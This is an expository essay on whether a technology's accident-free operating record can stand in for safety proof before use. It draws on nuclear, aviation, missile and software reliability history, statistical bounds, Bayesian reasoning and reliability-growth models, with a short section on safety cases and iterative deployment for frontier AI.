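# Accumulated operating experience as a substitute for prior safety demonstration

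## Proving safety first and learning it in use

Operating experience is the record of how a technology performs in real use, including its failures, near misses and long periods without incident. Engineers and regulators treat that record as evidence about safety. Their other main source of evidence is prior safety demonstration, in which analysis and testing show that a system's risk is acceptably low before it enters use. Most industries rely on both, in widely varying proportions. Aviation, nuclear power and rocketry have long faced the question of how far a good operating record can substitute for a missing prior demonstration. The question is newer for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

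Nuclear licensing relies heavily on prior demonstration. A large release of radiation requires a disturbance in the reactor, a protection system that fails to shut the reactor down, and physical barriers that fail to hold. Suppose, for illustration, that a disturbance happens once a year, that the protection system fails in one of every thousand disturbances, and that the barriers fail in one of every thousand cases where the protection system has failed. If these failures are independent, the analyst multiplies the figures and gets one release per million years of operation. Nobody can check this figure by waiting. The MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson explains in *Safety III* (2020) that measuring safety directly would take orders of magnitude longer than the pace of technological change allows, so the industry builds models of accidents and calculates the risk from them.

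American railways learned about one of their worst hazards through deaths and injuries among their workers. Workers coupled carriages by stepping between them, and by Leveson's account coupling accidents killed 16,000 of them and crippled 170,000 between 1888 and 1894. Managers blamed carelessness. Congress responded to the casualties by requiring automatic couplers in 1893, and three years later *Scientific American* reported that the death rate had already dropped by 35 per cent.

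### The working vocabulary

An exposure is one unit of operation in which a failure could have occurred, such as a flight hour, a reactor-year, a mile driven or a task completed. The failure rate is the expected number of failures per exposure. US Air Force aircraft had more than 10 serious mishaps per 100,000 flight hours in the mid-1950s and fewer than 2 by the late 1980s, according to the Air Force Safety Agency's *Air Force System Safety Handbook* (2000). A failure rate holds for a particular operating profile, which is the mix of conditions and demands that a system meets in use. For example, a lift that has carried only light loads has no record with heavy ones, however many trips it has made.

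A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't, because of chance or a last defence. A precursor contains part of the sequence leading to a serious accident, and may itself do damage. Leveson's *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (2003) repeats a story about the DC-10 airliner, whose baggage door failed in an accident at Windsor, Ontario, before a door failure caused the Paris crash. In the story, the head of the Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator, answered "Of course it is safe, we certified it" when an interviewer asked how he could still consider the door safe.

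A common-cause failure is the failure of several units from one shared fault or condition. In the reactor example above, if whatever defeats the protection system always defeats the barriers too, the calculated rate rises a thousandfold, to one release per thousand years. Leveson notes that replacing physical devices with software invalidates the assumption of independence, and duplicating a component does not protect against a design error that both copies contain. Shared faults weaken an operating record in the same way. An exposure is independent only if its outcome adds information that the other outcomes do not already provide, and a thousand trips by identical machines under identical conditions may provide little more evidence than a single trip.

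A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It was formally introduced in the British nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). The evidence may come from calculation, from tests or from years of service. The defining feature of a safety case is the reasoning that connects this evidence to the conclusion, and the burden of proof is on whoever wants to operate the system.

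### Fly-fix-fly

Lewis and Haug, in *The System Safety Handbook*, trace the name "fly-fix-fly" to early aviators' habit of flying an aircraft round a circuit, mending whatever broke, and flying it again until nothing more broke. They add that this worked for aircraft that flew low and slowly. According to Leveson, early aviators worked this way because experiment was the only way to learn before anyone had worked out the science of flight.

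In the mature form of this method, investigators reconstruct the causes of an accident, and engineers change the design or the procedure so that the same causes will not produce another. These changes eventually become part of standards, codes of practice and regulations, which bind even people who never heard of the original accident. Leveson credits this process with reducing the repetition of accidents with identical causes, but it cannot prevent the first accident of each kind because it starts only after an accident has happened.

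Learning from use also depends on designs changing slowly. Commercial aircraft and nuclear plants do change slowly, so a lesson from one model usually holds for the next. In her 2003 paper, Leveson counts "careful" fly-fix-fly among the reasons that both industries do well. Part of the earlier record stopped applying when airliners took up computerised flight controls and screen-based cockpits. She reports that accident rates on those aircraft rose and pilots began to make different kinds of errors.

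Leveson's 2020 account sounds harsher. She places fly-fix-fly very early in aviation's history and says engineers now keep it for very new concepts, using test pilots and wind tunnels instead of paying passengers. The two accounts are compatible if we distinguish between repair after failure as an entire safety programme, which aviation abandoned, and as a supplement to design analysis, which it kept.

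### Why the missile programmes gave it up

Well before it had missiles, the US Air Force had reason to be unhappy with learning from crashes. Between 1952 and 1966 it lost 7,715 aircraft, and 8,547 people died in them. Pilots got most of the blame. Some engineers disagreed. One of them, William Stieglitz, argued in a 1946 paper that manufacturers must design aeroplanes to be safe, just as they design them to be structurally strong.

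Ballistic missile explosions settled the argument because there were no pilots to blame for them. On the Atlas and Titan programmes of the 1950s, every designer, manager and engineer was responsible for safety, but nobody had it as a specific job. Faults in the interfaces between different teams' hardware went unnoticed until too late. Leveson writes that four of the 71 Atlas F missiles exploded in their silos during operational testing within 18 months of the model entering service. (The National Park Service's *Atlas ICBM* counts 72 missiles.)

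An Air Force manual that she quotes describes one of the losses. Engineers had sized the counterweights on a silo's lift for raising a fuelled missile to the surface to fire it, but had not considered that in an exercise the crew must lower it, still fuelled, to drain it. On the first attempt, the drive mechanism held until the last five feet. The missile then dropped and destroyed the silo, which had been 40 feet across, leaving a hole about 100 feet across. At another site, a test went ahead against the safety engineer's advice although oxygen had built up in the silo, and a fire destroyed the missile. Elsewhere, a single failure in a hydraulic system let a 120-ton door fall, killing five people. Some launches failed because someone had fitted gyroscopes or electrical plugs the wrong way round.

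Much of this could probably have been discovered on paper. A reviewer who asked how a fuelled missile gets back down the shaft might well have caught the counterweight fault before it destroyed a silo. Once the explosions had exposed the faults, the "fix" in fly-fix-fly was unaffordable. Leveson says the necessary modifications would have cost so much that the Air Force retired the whole weapon and hurried its successor, Minuteman, into service. In its own history, Air Force Global Strike Command emphasizes liquid fuel, which made the early missiles dangerous to operate, expensive to maintain and hard to deploy. The explanations overlap, and on either one the most important repairs were made in a different missile.

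The objections to fly-fix-fly were that a fleet of seventy-odd missiles offers few chances to learn, each loss removes a noticeable share of the force, and the Defense Department would not accept even one accident involving nuclear warheads as a way to learn. Cost alone would have been a reason to object. The Air Force Safety Agency points out that while the aircraft mishap rate fell to under a fifth of its mid-1950s level, annual losses rose from around $100 million to nearly $1 billion, and the roughly 50 aircraft lost in 1989 were equivalent to an entire fighter wing.

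System safety replaced it. In this branch of engineering, designers look for hazards during design and treat the machine, its software, its crew and its management as one system. A hazard here is a state of the system that can lead to a loss, such as a fuelled missile on a lift that cannot hold it. Designers first try to make the state impossible. If they can't, they make it rarer, then give the system a way out of it, and only as a last resort limit the damage. An early tool was the fault tree, in which an analyst starts from an unwanted event and works backwards through every combination of failures that could produce it.

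The Air Force issued its first system safety specification for missiles in 1962, and Minuteman became the first weapon whose contract required a formal system safety programme. The Defense Department extended the requirement to all its development contracts in 1966 and in July 1969 published MIL-STD-882, the military standard that defines the method. A revision, MIL-STD-882E, still appears in an Air Force instruction supplement of May 2026.

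The evidence that the new method worked is weaker than its reputation suggests. The Air Force Safety Agency compares two Navy fighters with somewhat similar missions. Through 1981, the F-4, which had no formal system safety programme, had 9.52 accidents from material failure per 100,000 hours, while the F-14, whose airframe had such a programme, had 5.77. The agency concedes that this proves little, since the aircraft were built by different contractors with different levels of technology. The F-14 also needed 66 safety changes between 1973 and 1982, at a cost of at least $110 million, so prior analysis had evidently missed many problems that were found only in use.

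### Three claims and three conditions

People who appeal to operating experience may be making any of three claims, and arguments about new technologies often slide between them.

The boldest claim is that operating experience replaces prior demonstration. As with early aeroplanes, a system enters use without adequate proof that it is safe, and the case for its safety then rests entirely on the record it builds up in operation.

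A more modest claim is that operating experience *supplements* prior demonstration. Developers demonstrate safety before operation begins, and the operating record then adds confidence or shows whether the demonstration's assumptions still hold. Regulators collect event reports from nuclear plants and audit airlines partly for this purpose.

Experience can also correct a prior demonstration by showing that an accepted proof was wrong. The DC-10 door, for example, failed after it had been certified. This kind of correction requires that someone first attempted a proof, and that regulators are willing to overturn it based on the operating record.

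Modern aviation, often cited as a triumph of learning by doing, has greatly reduced its accident rate. Its record is good evidence that operating experience can supplement and correct a prior safety demonstration, but poor evidence that it can replace one. Leveson calls it "gross irresponsibility" to leave accidents uninvestigated, and also to base aviation safety on investigating them.

Organisations can also come to rely on operating experience instead of prior safety analysis without deciding to. In 1999 a Titan IV rocket left a Milstar military satellite in a useless orbit. According to Leveson, the programme office had cut back its system safety work because it believed operations no longer needed it, and its risk analysis covered only problems that had occurred on earlier launches. The analysts rated the preparation of the software constants a low risk because it had never caused trouble,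 but it was a critical factor in a loss of more than $1.2 billion.

For experience to replace prior demonstration, three conditions have to hold:

- There must be many independent units, because a handful of units, or thousands that share the same fault, yield too few separate outcomes to reveal a failure rate.
- Serious accidents must have observable precursors, because otherwise the first sign of a fault is the catastrophe itself.
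- Failures must be survivable, because after a loss that nobody can absorb there is no repaired system and no next attempt.

Early aviation came reasonably close to meeting all of these conditions. Atlas F had too few missiles, and its failures were barely tolerable even though no warhead detonated. There were warning signs, at least in the silo that filled with oxygen, but the people in charge overrode them.

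### Why the question has reached AI

Developers of frontier AI have borrowed the safety case from older industries, but it does not yet suit AI well. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) sketched what one might contain. Their illustrative target was a less than one in ten million chance per year that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths. For the models of that time, they proposed using tests to argue that the model was unable to do serious harm. That argument stops working as models become more capable, and they wrote that nobody yet knew how to reliably assure the safety of systems with significantly more dangerous abilities.

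Two years later, Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety engineering, found that the gap remained. In their reading of the published work, an AI safety case typically argues that a model is safe to release because its developer looked for problems at the point of release and found none. An aircraft engine maker argues from decisions made throughout development, and firing birds at the engine is one step among many. They think better methods can narrow the gap, but they say no other safety-critical industry would accept the present argument. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, but the older standard at least requires reasons to expect safety beyond a failure to observe harm.

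Companies still release the models, often in steps, and use what they observe at each step to improve the safeguards before the next. This practice, called iterative deployment, relies on operating experience for much of the assurance that calculation provides in reactor licensing. All running copies of a model, called instances, share the same weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, so any fault in the weights is present in every instance.

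## What a record without accidents can prove

A machine that has run a thousand times without failing may still have a failure rate well above zero. For example, a machine that fails on average once in 5,000 runs will usually get through its first thousand. A clean record rules out only failure rates high enough to make such a record very unlikely. The confidence bound is the highest failure rate compatible with the record at a stated level of confidence.

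Suppose exposures are independent and each has the same small chance p of failure. The chance of no failure in n exposures is then (1 − p)ⁿ, which for small p is very close to e⁻ᵖⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5 per cent. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, pn must be about 3, and the bound is 3/n. For 99 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. A thousand flights without an accident therefore support a claim, at 95 per cent confidence, of fewer than about three accidents per thousand flights. This confidence level means that a system worse than the bound would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of producing such a record. It is not the probability that the claim is true.

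Airliners show how demanding this is. Regulators require that a catastrophic failure be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the entire operational life of all aircraft of a type. In *Software Verification and System Assurance* (2009), the computer scientist John Rushby explains how engineers turn this requirement into a number. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about ten million flight hours. If analysts identify a hundred different failures that could bring an aircraft down, each can be allowed a rate of roughly one per billion hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. By the 3/n rule, showing this from a clean record takes three billion hours, which is 300 times what the fleet will ever fly. The same problem arises whenever a failure must be too rare to expect in a fleet's lifetime, because the fleet will not fly enough hours to confirm that rate.

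### What the bound takes for granted

The 3/n bound assumes that the failure rate is constant, the system and its operating profile do not change, exposures are independent, and somebody notices every failure. Real records often violate at least one of these assumptions.

A failure rate can look constant and then change suddenly. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without failure by the end of 28 February 2020. The 3/n rule would then put its failure rate below one per 11,680 hours, but the program would fail the next day. Running more copies would not have revealed the fault sooner, because they would all have reached the date together.

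Any change to a system, even a repair, restarts the count of accident-free operation unless engineers can show that the change did no harm. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a program. The only way they see to gain confidence in a repair is to run the program for a long time afterwards and see no failure arise from it.

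The operating profile can change in ways that nobody thinks to check. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, describes software with a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. The supplier's logs will usually not contain that combination, so the software can fail repeatedly for a customer whose inputs otherwise match the logs. In another of his examples, developers assured assessors that their software did not depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working as intended. An earlier record of any length could not have revealed this dependence if the signal had always been present.

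If outcomes are not independent, the sample size n overstates the evidence. If a thousand machines would either all fail together or all survive, their thousand failure-free outcomes count as one observation, and the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the chance of failure rises from 0.3 per cent to 95 per cent.

Missed failures weaken the bound in proportion. If observers catch only half of all failures, a record that looks clean supports a bound of 6/n instead of 3/n. A log may also count the failures of a vehicle's safety monitor without recording whether it braked needlessly or did not brake when it should have. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, show that even a cautious reading of such a log can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions.

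### Two papers from the early 1990s

As computers took over flight controls and reactor protection, two pairs of researchers worked out what testing could show about them. At NASA, Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its average time to failure is about ten billion hours. They calculated how long testers would have to wait, on average, to see one failure:

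| Copies on test | Expected wait for one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Even after that wait, the estimate would be crude, because one failure is weak evidence about a rate. They added that such systems usually cost too much to put more than ten copies on test.

Redundancy does not remove the need for impractically long tests, because testers would have to show that the redundant programs fail independently. Suppose that separate teams write three versions of a program and the system acts on the majority answer. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the versions fail independently, any given pair will fail together only about once in ten billion hours. Testers could measure the individual rates and multiply them, but Butler and Finelli show why they can't establish the independence this calculation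 assumes. If joint failures really happened once in ten million hours, a hundred years of testing would most likely produce none, and the testers would be tempted to conclude that the versions were independent. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had already given reason to doubt independence when they ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence predicted. Experiments like theirs cannot confirm independence in programs that almost never fail, though they can refute it in programs that fail fairly often.

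Littlewood and Strigini asked how likely a system is to keep working, given that it has worked so far. If an assessor starts with almost no opinion and treats every failure rate as equally plausible, the chance of surviving another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). This is one half when t equals t₀, so to have an even chance of a billion further hours without failure, the assessor must already have seen a billion. Requiring a higher chance shortens the period considerably. After a year without failure, the formula gives a 95 per cent chance of surviving only the next 19 days.

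Littlewood and Strigini admitted that this starting point was rather unrealistic, because assessors nearly always know something about how a system was built. But they argued that no reasonable way of representing ignorance would close a gap of several orders of magnitude. They also examined other kinds of evidence, including good development practice, mathematical proof and the record of similar products, and found that combining them all helped, but not enough. They concluded that nobody could yet validate ultra-high reliability in systems that depend on complex software.

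Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and found that their basic message still held. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, but the doubt was now whether the test equipment would reproduce real conditions and recognise a wrong answer. Requirements had meanwhile become stricter. The protection system of the UK EPR, a proposed British reactor, was supposed to fail no more than once in a billion demands, a requirement a hundred times stricter than the one for Sizewell B twenty years earlier.

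They also corrected a common misreading, that they had set a fixed limit on what anyone can demonstrate, often given as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They thought it would be absurd to apply one limit to every system, because the limit depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it. They said that if they rewrote the paper, they would put more emphasis on the possibility that a safety claim is wrong.

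### Why prior belief matters so much

Bayesian updating assigns a probability to that possibility. Before looking at the record, the assessor gives each possible failure rate a probability, and these probabilities form the prior. The assessor then raises or lowers each one according to how likely the record would be at that failure rate, which produces the posterior.

A record without failures fits all sufficiently low failure rates almost equally well. If a system fails on average once per 100,000 hours, it has a 99 per cent chance of running for 1,000 hours without failing. If it fails once per billion hours, a failure-free run of that length is practically certain. Such a run is therefore very weak evidence for one rate over the other, although the two differ by a factor of 10,000. An assessor who strongly favoured one of them beforehand will favour it almost as strongly afterwards. When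 there are many failures, assessors who started with different priors soon agree, because only a narrow range of rates fits the count.

Littlewood and Strigini examined what an assessor would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 hours without failure, that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours. In one of the priors that lead to this conclusion, the assessor gave the system a 46 per cent chance of lasting that long before the test began, so the test added four percentage points.

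Strong priors can be badly wrong. As Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, recall, the early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, despite expensive development and checking. In a later paper, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, the same researchers calculate what such doubt does to the risk of a new system. Suppose assessors are 99 per cent sure that the chance of an accident is at most one in a billion per flight, but accept that if they are wrong it could be as high as one in a thousand. The risk on the next flight is then bounded by

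0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵,

or about one in 100,000, ten thousand times the certified figure. Nearly all of it comes from the 1 per cent doubt. Proving an even lower rate with the same confidence would make practically no difference.

An accident-free record of ordinary length is weak evidence that a system is extremely safe, but fairly strong evidence that its certification was not wildly wrong. Confirming a failure rate of one in a billion flights takes billions of flights, but a system that actually fails once in a thousand flights has only about a 5 per cent chance of completing its first 3,000 without a failure.

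### Using the worst defensible prior

Few assessors can justify a complete prior, with a probability for every possible failure rate, but they may be able to defend a single statement, such as "we are 90 per cent sure that the rate is below this figure". Many priors fit such a statement, and conservative Bayesian inference uses the one that gives the least support to the safety claim. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) gives a formula for this that works equally well for flight hours.

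Suppose an assessor wants to be 95 per cent sure of the claim that a piece of equipment fails less than once per million hours. Its designers aimed for one failure per hundred million hours, and the assessor is 90 per cent sure, from analysis and testing, that they succeeded. The worst prior puts the whole 90 per cent exactly at the designers' goal, since any lower failure rate would help the claim. It puts the remaining 10 per cent just above one failure per million hours, where the claim is only just false and so takes the most failure-free operation to rule out.

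The assessor begins with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the claim and needs 19 to 1, a probability of 95 per cent, so clean operation has to multiply the odds by a little over two. After n hours it has multiplied them by e^((10⁻⁶ − 10⁻⁸)n), which reaches the required level at about 755,000 hours. The 3/n rule requires three million. Zhao and colleagues find the same fourfold reduction for driverless cars, from 275 million fatality-free miles to 69 million.

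The saving depends heavily on the strength of the prior evidence. If the assessor is 80 per cent sure that the designers met their goal, the requirement is about 1.6 million hours. At 50 per cent there is almost no saving, and at 10 per cent the requirement rises to 5.2 million hours, well above the simple rule. An assessor who is already 95 per cent sure needs no operating experience at all. The saving therefore comes from prior demonstration, which replaces evidence that the record would otherwise have to provide. The method also does not make the airliner requirement achievable, since a quarter of three billion hours is still about 750 million.

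However long the equipment runs, this prior never supports a claim better than the designers' goal, because the assessor offered no reason to believe anything better. The worst prior also depends on which measure of reliability is being assessed. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a follow-up by the same research group, shows that reusing a prior worked out for one measure to assess another gives overly optimistic results.

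### Extending operation in steps

Companies often start with a few units and add more as the accident-free record grows. In their 2022 paper, Bishop and colleagues ask how much future operation such a record can justify. They start from the probability that the system has no dangerous design fault, in which case it will never cause an accident of the kind in question. Otherwise, the worst case is a fault that causes accidents rarely enough to have stayed hidden so far but often enough to cause one soon.

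An assessor who is initially 90 per cent confident that there is no such fault can, after a record without accidents, be at least 94 per cent confident that there will be none over a further period five times as long. The following table gives the prior probability an assessor needs for 95 per cent confidence over periods of different lengths.

| Further operation, as a multiple of past operation | Prior probability of no dangerous fault |
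|---|---|
| 0.04 | 7% |
| 0.2 | 50% |
| 1 | 82% |
| 5 | 92% |
| 100 | 95% |

With a weak prior, each step has to be small compared with the experience already gained. A very strong prior allows enormous steps, but then almost all the confidence comes from the prior.

These multiples count units of operation, which a growing fleet accumulates faster and faster. In the fivefold case, one clean year supports the next five if the fleet stays the same size. If the company starts from zero and adds vehicles at a constant rate, total operation grows with the square of time, so it reaches six times its first-year level after √6, or about 2.45, years. The clean year then supports only about another year and a half.

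Sudden expansion more sharply shortens the period that a company can be confident about. Bishop and colleagues imagine a company that runs five self-driving vehicles in a mine or factory for two years without an accident. If it kept the same five vehicles, it could be confident about the next ten years. If it starts adding ten vehicles a month, the period drops to ten months. If it instead adds three a month for the first year and ten a month after that, the period is 15.4 months. The company can therefore choose a growth rate that keeps the period long enough to act in.

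This argument is a sound basis for cautious expansion, but it applies to fewer systems than the idea of gradual release might suggest. A simple safety monitor in a controlled environment could plausibly have a good chance of containing no dangerous fault. Bishop and colleagues do not expect this of a car on public roads, where they think the method suits only the early period of use. The system must also stay the same, or its developers must show convincingly that each update does not make it less safe. A single accident invalidates the argument because it proves that a dangerous fault exists.

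### "Proven in use"

Some safety standards let engineers use a product's past operation as evidence that it is safe to reuse. The best known is IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic and programmable safety systems. It grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, with 4 the most demanding. According to *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020), a component counts as "proven in use" only if the software binary and the processor chip are exactly the same as in the earlier use and the history covers a long period, such as a year or more.

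An annex to the standard, Annex D, suggests how much failure-free history would support each level for software. It is guidance, not a requirement. Daniels and Tudor reproduce its figures, which follow the same 3/n and 4.6/n rules:

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours, 95% confidence | Failure-free hours, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 3 billion | 4.6 billion |
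| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 300 million | 460 million |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 30 million | 46 million |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 3 million | 4.6 million |

(The last cell in their copy has 460,000 hours, which must be an error, since 99 per cent confidence cannot require less evidence than 95 per cent.) For functions that act only on demand, such as an emergency shutdown, 95 per cent confidence requires from 300 failure-free demands at SIL 1 to 300,000 at SIL 4.

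The annex requires ten times as many operating hours as Ladkin's table, because it requires enough to support the lowest failure rate in each band, while the table requires only enough to support the highest. Ladkin describes a client who had about 100 million failure-free hours on an operating system and wanted to use it for a SIL 3 function. That is more than his table requires but less than the annex does.

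Ladkin's main objection is that the client's hours may not count at all. The formula assumes that the software is equally likely to fail in the next minute whether it started a second ago or a month ago, but an operating system accumulates internal state as it runs. The client could instead treat each complete run, from start-up to shutdown, as one exposure, but a run would then include every input and its timing. Such sequences practically never repeat, and nobody can show that future ones will resemble past ones. Ladkin calls the exercise close to infeasible, although the annex describes its approach as particularly appropriate for operating systems.

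A more basic difficulty is that proven-in-use arguments assume an unchanged operating profile, and this assumption is most doubtful in the cases where engineers need the arguments. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) explains that engineers need them when they want to use an existing product in a different environment from the one it was developed for.

Daniels and Tudor go further and reject most statistical claims about software. Rushby sets out the usual argument for such claims, which is that a fault causes a failure whenever certain circumstances arise, and those circumstances arise with some probability. Daniels and Tudor object that the chance of failure varies from run to run, because it depends on what the program has stored from earlier runs and on changing surroundings. Their objection undermines the assumption that software failure rates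 are constant, but it does not rule out such rates altogether. In practice, the two sides differ less than this suggests. Daniels and Tudor accept that a constant chance of failure may be a fair assumption for a simple interlock that stores nothing between uses. Ladkin accepts it for protection systems that return to a fixed starting state after each demand. Rushby notes that testers have assessed a reactor protection system in this way, and he considers such testing feasible down to about one failure in 10,000 demands.

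Daniels and Tudor prefer to rely on rigorous development and mathematical proof, but they also appeal to operating experience. In nearly 30 years, they write, no airliner has been lost in passenger service because software developed to the aviation standard DO-178B failed to implement its requirements correctly. This record covers many different programs developed by the same method. Littlewood and Strigini also gave a formula for such records. If a method has succeeded in all n of its past projects, and the assessor began with no opinion, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After twenty successes in twenty projects, the chance of failure on the next is still 1 in 22. The record also excludes accidents in which the software met its requirements but the requirements were unsafe. Daniels and Tudor put both Boeing 737 MAX crashes in that category.

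## How failure rates fall when faults are found and repaired

People who operate a dangerous machine usually repair the faults they find, and the failure rate usually falls. Engineers call this reliability growth. Counting accident-free hours does not account for this change, because it treats the system as fixed. The repairs in fly-fix-fly could make an unproven system safe, whereas a clean record can only show how safe the system already is. Repair can cut a high failure rate quickly, but each further improvement tends to take much longer than the last.

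### The repair loop

Reliability improves only when every step in removing a fault succeeds. Something in operation must trigger the fault, someone must notice the failure, investigators must find its cause, engineers must design a repair, and the repair must reach every unit in service without introducing a new fault. *Reliability Growth Management* (2011), a US Department of Defense handbook for developers of military equipment, describes much the same process.

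A fault remains in a system if nothing triggers it. Testers tend to exercise the parts of a system they know, and Brady, Anderson and Ball report in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species* that, in their experience, important bugs often turn up quite quickly when a team hands "tested" software to another tester. For a similar problem in hardware, a US National Academies panel that reviewed reliability growth methods in 2015 gives the example of engineers who test a system in the cold, repair what breaks, and then test it in the heat. The system may fail more often than before, although it contains fewer faults.

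Some failures go unnoticed. Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, point out that a computer can store a wrong value and fail because of it after a long period of proper service. They also observe that users of office software often blame themselves when it misbehaves, so they don't report the bug.

Even a reported failure may not reveal its cause. In systems that respond to events as they happen, the symptoms can be so hard to interpret that the same fault has to cause several failures before anyone identifies it.

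Managers may decide not to repair a fault once it is found, perhaps because it is in a bought-in component. When engineers change the design, they rarely eliminate the problem. In the Department of Defense's historical data, a repair removed on average 70 per cent of the failure rate of the fault it addressed, though software repairs may do better. Reliability can therefore improve only so far. Suppose managers are willing to repair faults that account for 95 per cent of the initial failure rate, which the handbook treats as an ambitious but realistic share. Once engineers have found and repaired all of them, the remaining failure rate is the untouched 5 per cent plus 30 per cent of the other 95, or about a third of the original. The mean time between failures, the inverse of the failure rate, can about triple but no more, however long testing continues.

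A repair also has to reach the machines in use. According to the handbook, a stopgap fitted during testing may differ from the change that goes into production, in which case the test results are weak evidence about the production version. Each unit keeps failing at the old rate until it receives the repair. A software update can reach a whole fleet almost at once, but a faulty update gives the whole fleet a new fault.

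*Evaluation of Software Dependability* (Littlewood, 1996) says that repairs often introduce new faults. The British nuclear industry therefore requires a program's reliability to be demonstrated from scratch after any change.

### Repairing the trigger or the cause

The trigger of a failure is the condition that activates a fault, and the cause is the fault itself. When the program described earlier, which mishandles 29 February, fails in 2020, operators can restart it the next morning, but this only restores service. A programmer can add an exception for 29 February 2020, which deals with the trigger, but the program will fail again in 2024. Only a correct rule for leap years removes the cause. After any of these responses, the program would run for almost four years without a failure from this fault, so operators couldn't tell from the operating record in that period whether the fault had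 been removed.

*A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1996) treats a software fault as a region in the space of possible inputs. The program fails whenever an input lands in the region, so the fault's failure rate is the combined frequency of all the inputs there. Suppose a region contains 50 inputs, each of which arises once in 10,000 hours. The fault then causes a failure about once in 200 hours. Correcting the fault removes all of this failure rate, but if engineers block only the input that they saw cause a failure, they remove one-fiftieth of it. The 49 remaining inputs can also become much more frequent when the operating profile changes.

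Blocking a trigger is still a reasonable emergency measure. An order never to lower a fuelled missile would have prevented the explosion at the Atlas F silo, where the lift could not hold one on the way down. But the crew would then have had no way to finish the exercise, and in practice people find reasons to break such orders.

### Duane's law and the Crow-AMSAA model

In 1964 an engineer named Duane published an analysis of failures in equipment under development. According to SaRS, the British Safety and Reliability Society, his data covered hydro-mechanical devices, aircraft generators and a jet engine, among other systems. He plotted the average failure rate so far against the total test time so far, with both axes on logarithmic scales, and the points fell roughly on a straight line. In symbols,

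C(t) = N(t)/t = λt^(−α).

Here t is the total operating time, N(t) is the number of failures up to that time, and C(t) is the average failure rate over the whole period. The constant λ sets the general level of failures. The growth exponent α is the steepness of the line. If α is zero, the failure rate stays constant, and the closer α is to one, the faster the rate falls.

The average includes all the early failures, so the current failure rate is lower, at (1 − α)λt^(−α). The current mean time between failures therefore grows in proportion to t^α. If α is 0.4, ten times the operating hours multiply it by 10^0.4, or about 2.5. Multiplying it by a thousand requires 1,000^(1/0.4), or about 32 million, times the hours. Equipment with a mean time between failures of 100 hours after its first 1,000 hours of testing would need about 32 billion hours to reach 100,000.

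Duane thought that an exponent of 0.5 would do for everything. The Department of Defense calls this unrealistic and reports an average of 0.34 for past systems whose use is measured in time or distance, with a range from 0.23 to 0.53. The required hours are extremely sensitive to the exponent:

| Growth exponent α | Improvement from ten times the hours | Hours needed for a thousandfold improvement |
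|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | 1.7 times | 11 trillion times as many |
| 0.34 | 2.2 times | 670 million times as many |
| 0.40 | 2.5 times | 32 million times as many |
| 0.53 | 3.4 times | 460,000 times as many |

Duane's line makes no allowance for chance. A development team may have a lucky month, and the line offers no way to tell luck from improvement. In 1974 Crow turned the line into a probability model, which the US Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity (AMSAA) popularised. In the Crow-AMSAA model, failures arrive at random, and their expected rate at time t is

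ρ(t) = λβt^(β−1).

The expected number of failures up to time t is λt^β, where λ and t mean the same as before and β is 1 − α. The system is improving if β is below one and getting worse if β is above one. If β is one, the failure rate is constant, as the 3/n rule requires. Engineers can use the model to put a margin of error around the current failure rate and to check whether a record fits the assumed pattern.

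The model has some odd features. It gives a new system an infinite failure rate at the moment testing starts. The National Academies panel notes that reliability in the model also rises smoothly during a test, when nobody is changing the system, although real improvement comes in jumps as engineers install repairs.

### Why later repairs achieve less

Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper shows the slowdown in a military command and control system. By the 40th failure, testers had run it for 6,380 units of time, and its estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 units. By the 130th failure they had run it nearly twelve times as long, but the mean time to failure had risen only to 1,054, or 3.6 times as long. At first they had needed 22 hours of testing for each hour of mean time to failure, and by the end they needed 70. (This works out at a growth exponent of about 0.53, which is good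 by the handbook's standards.)

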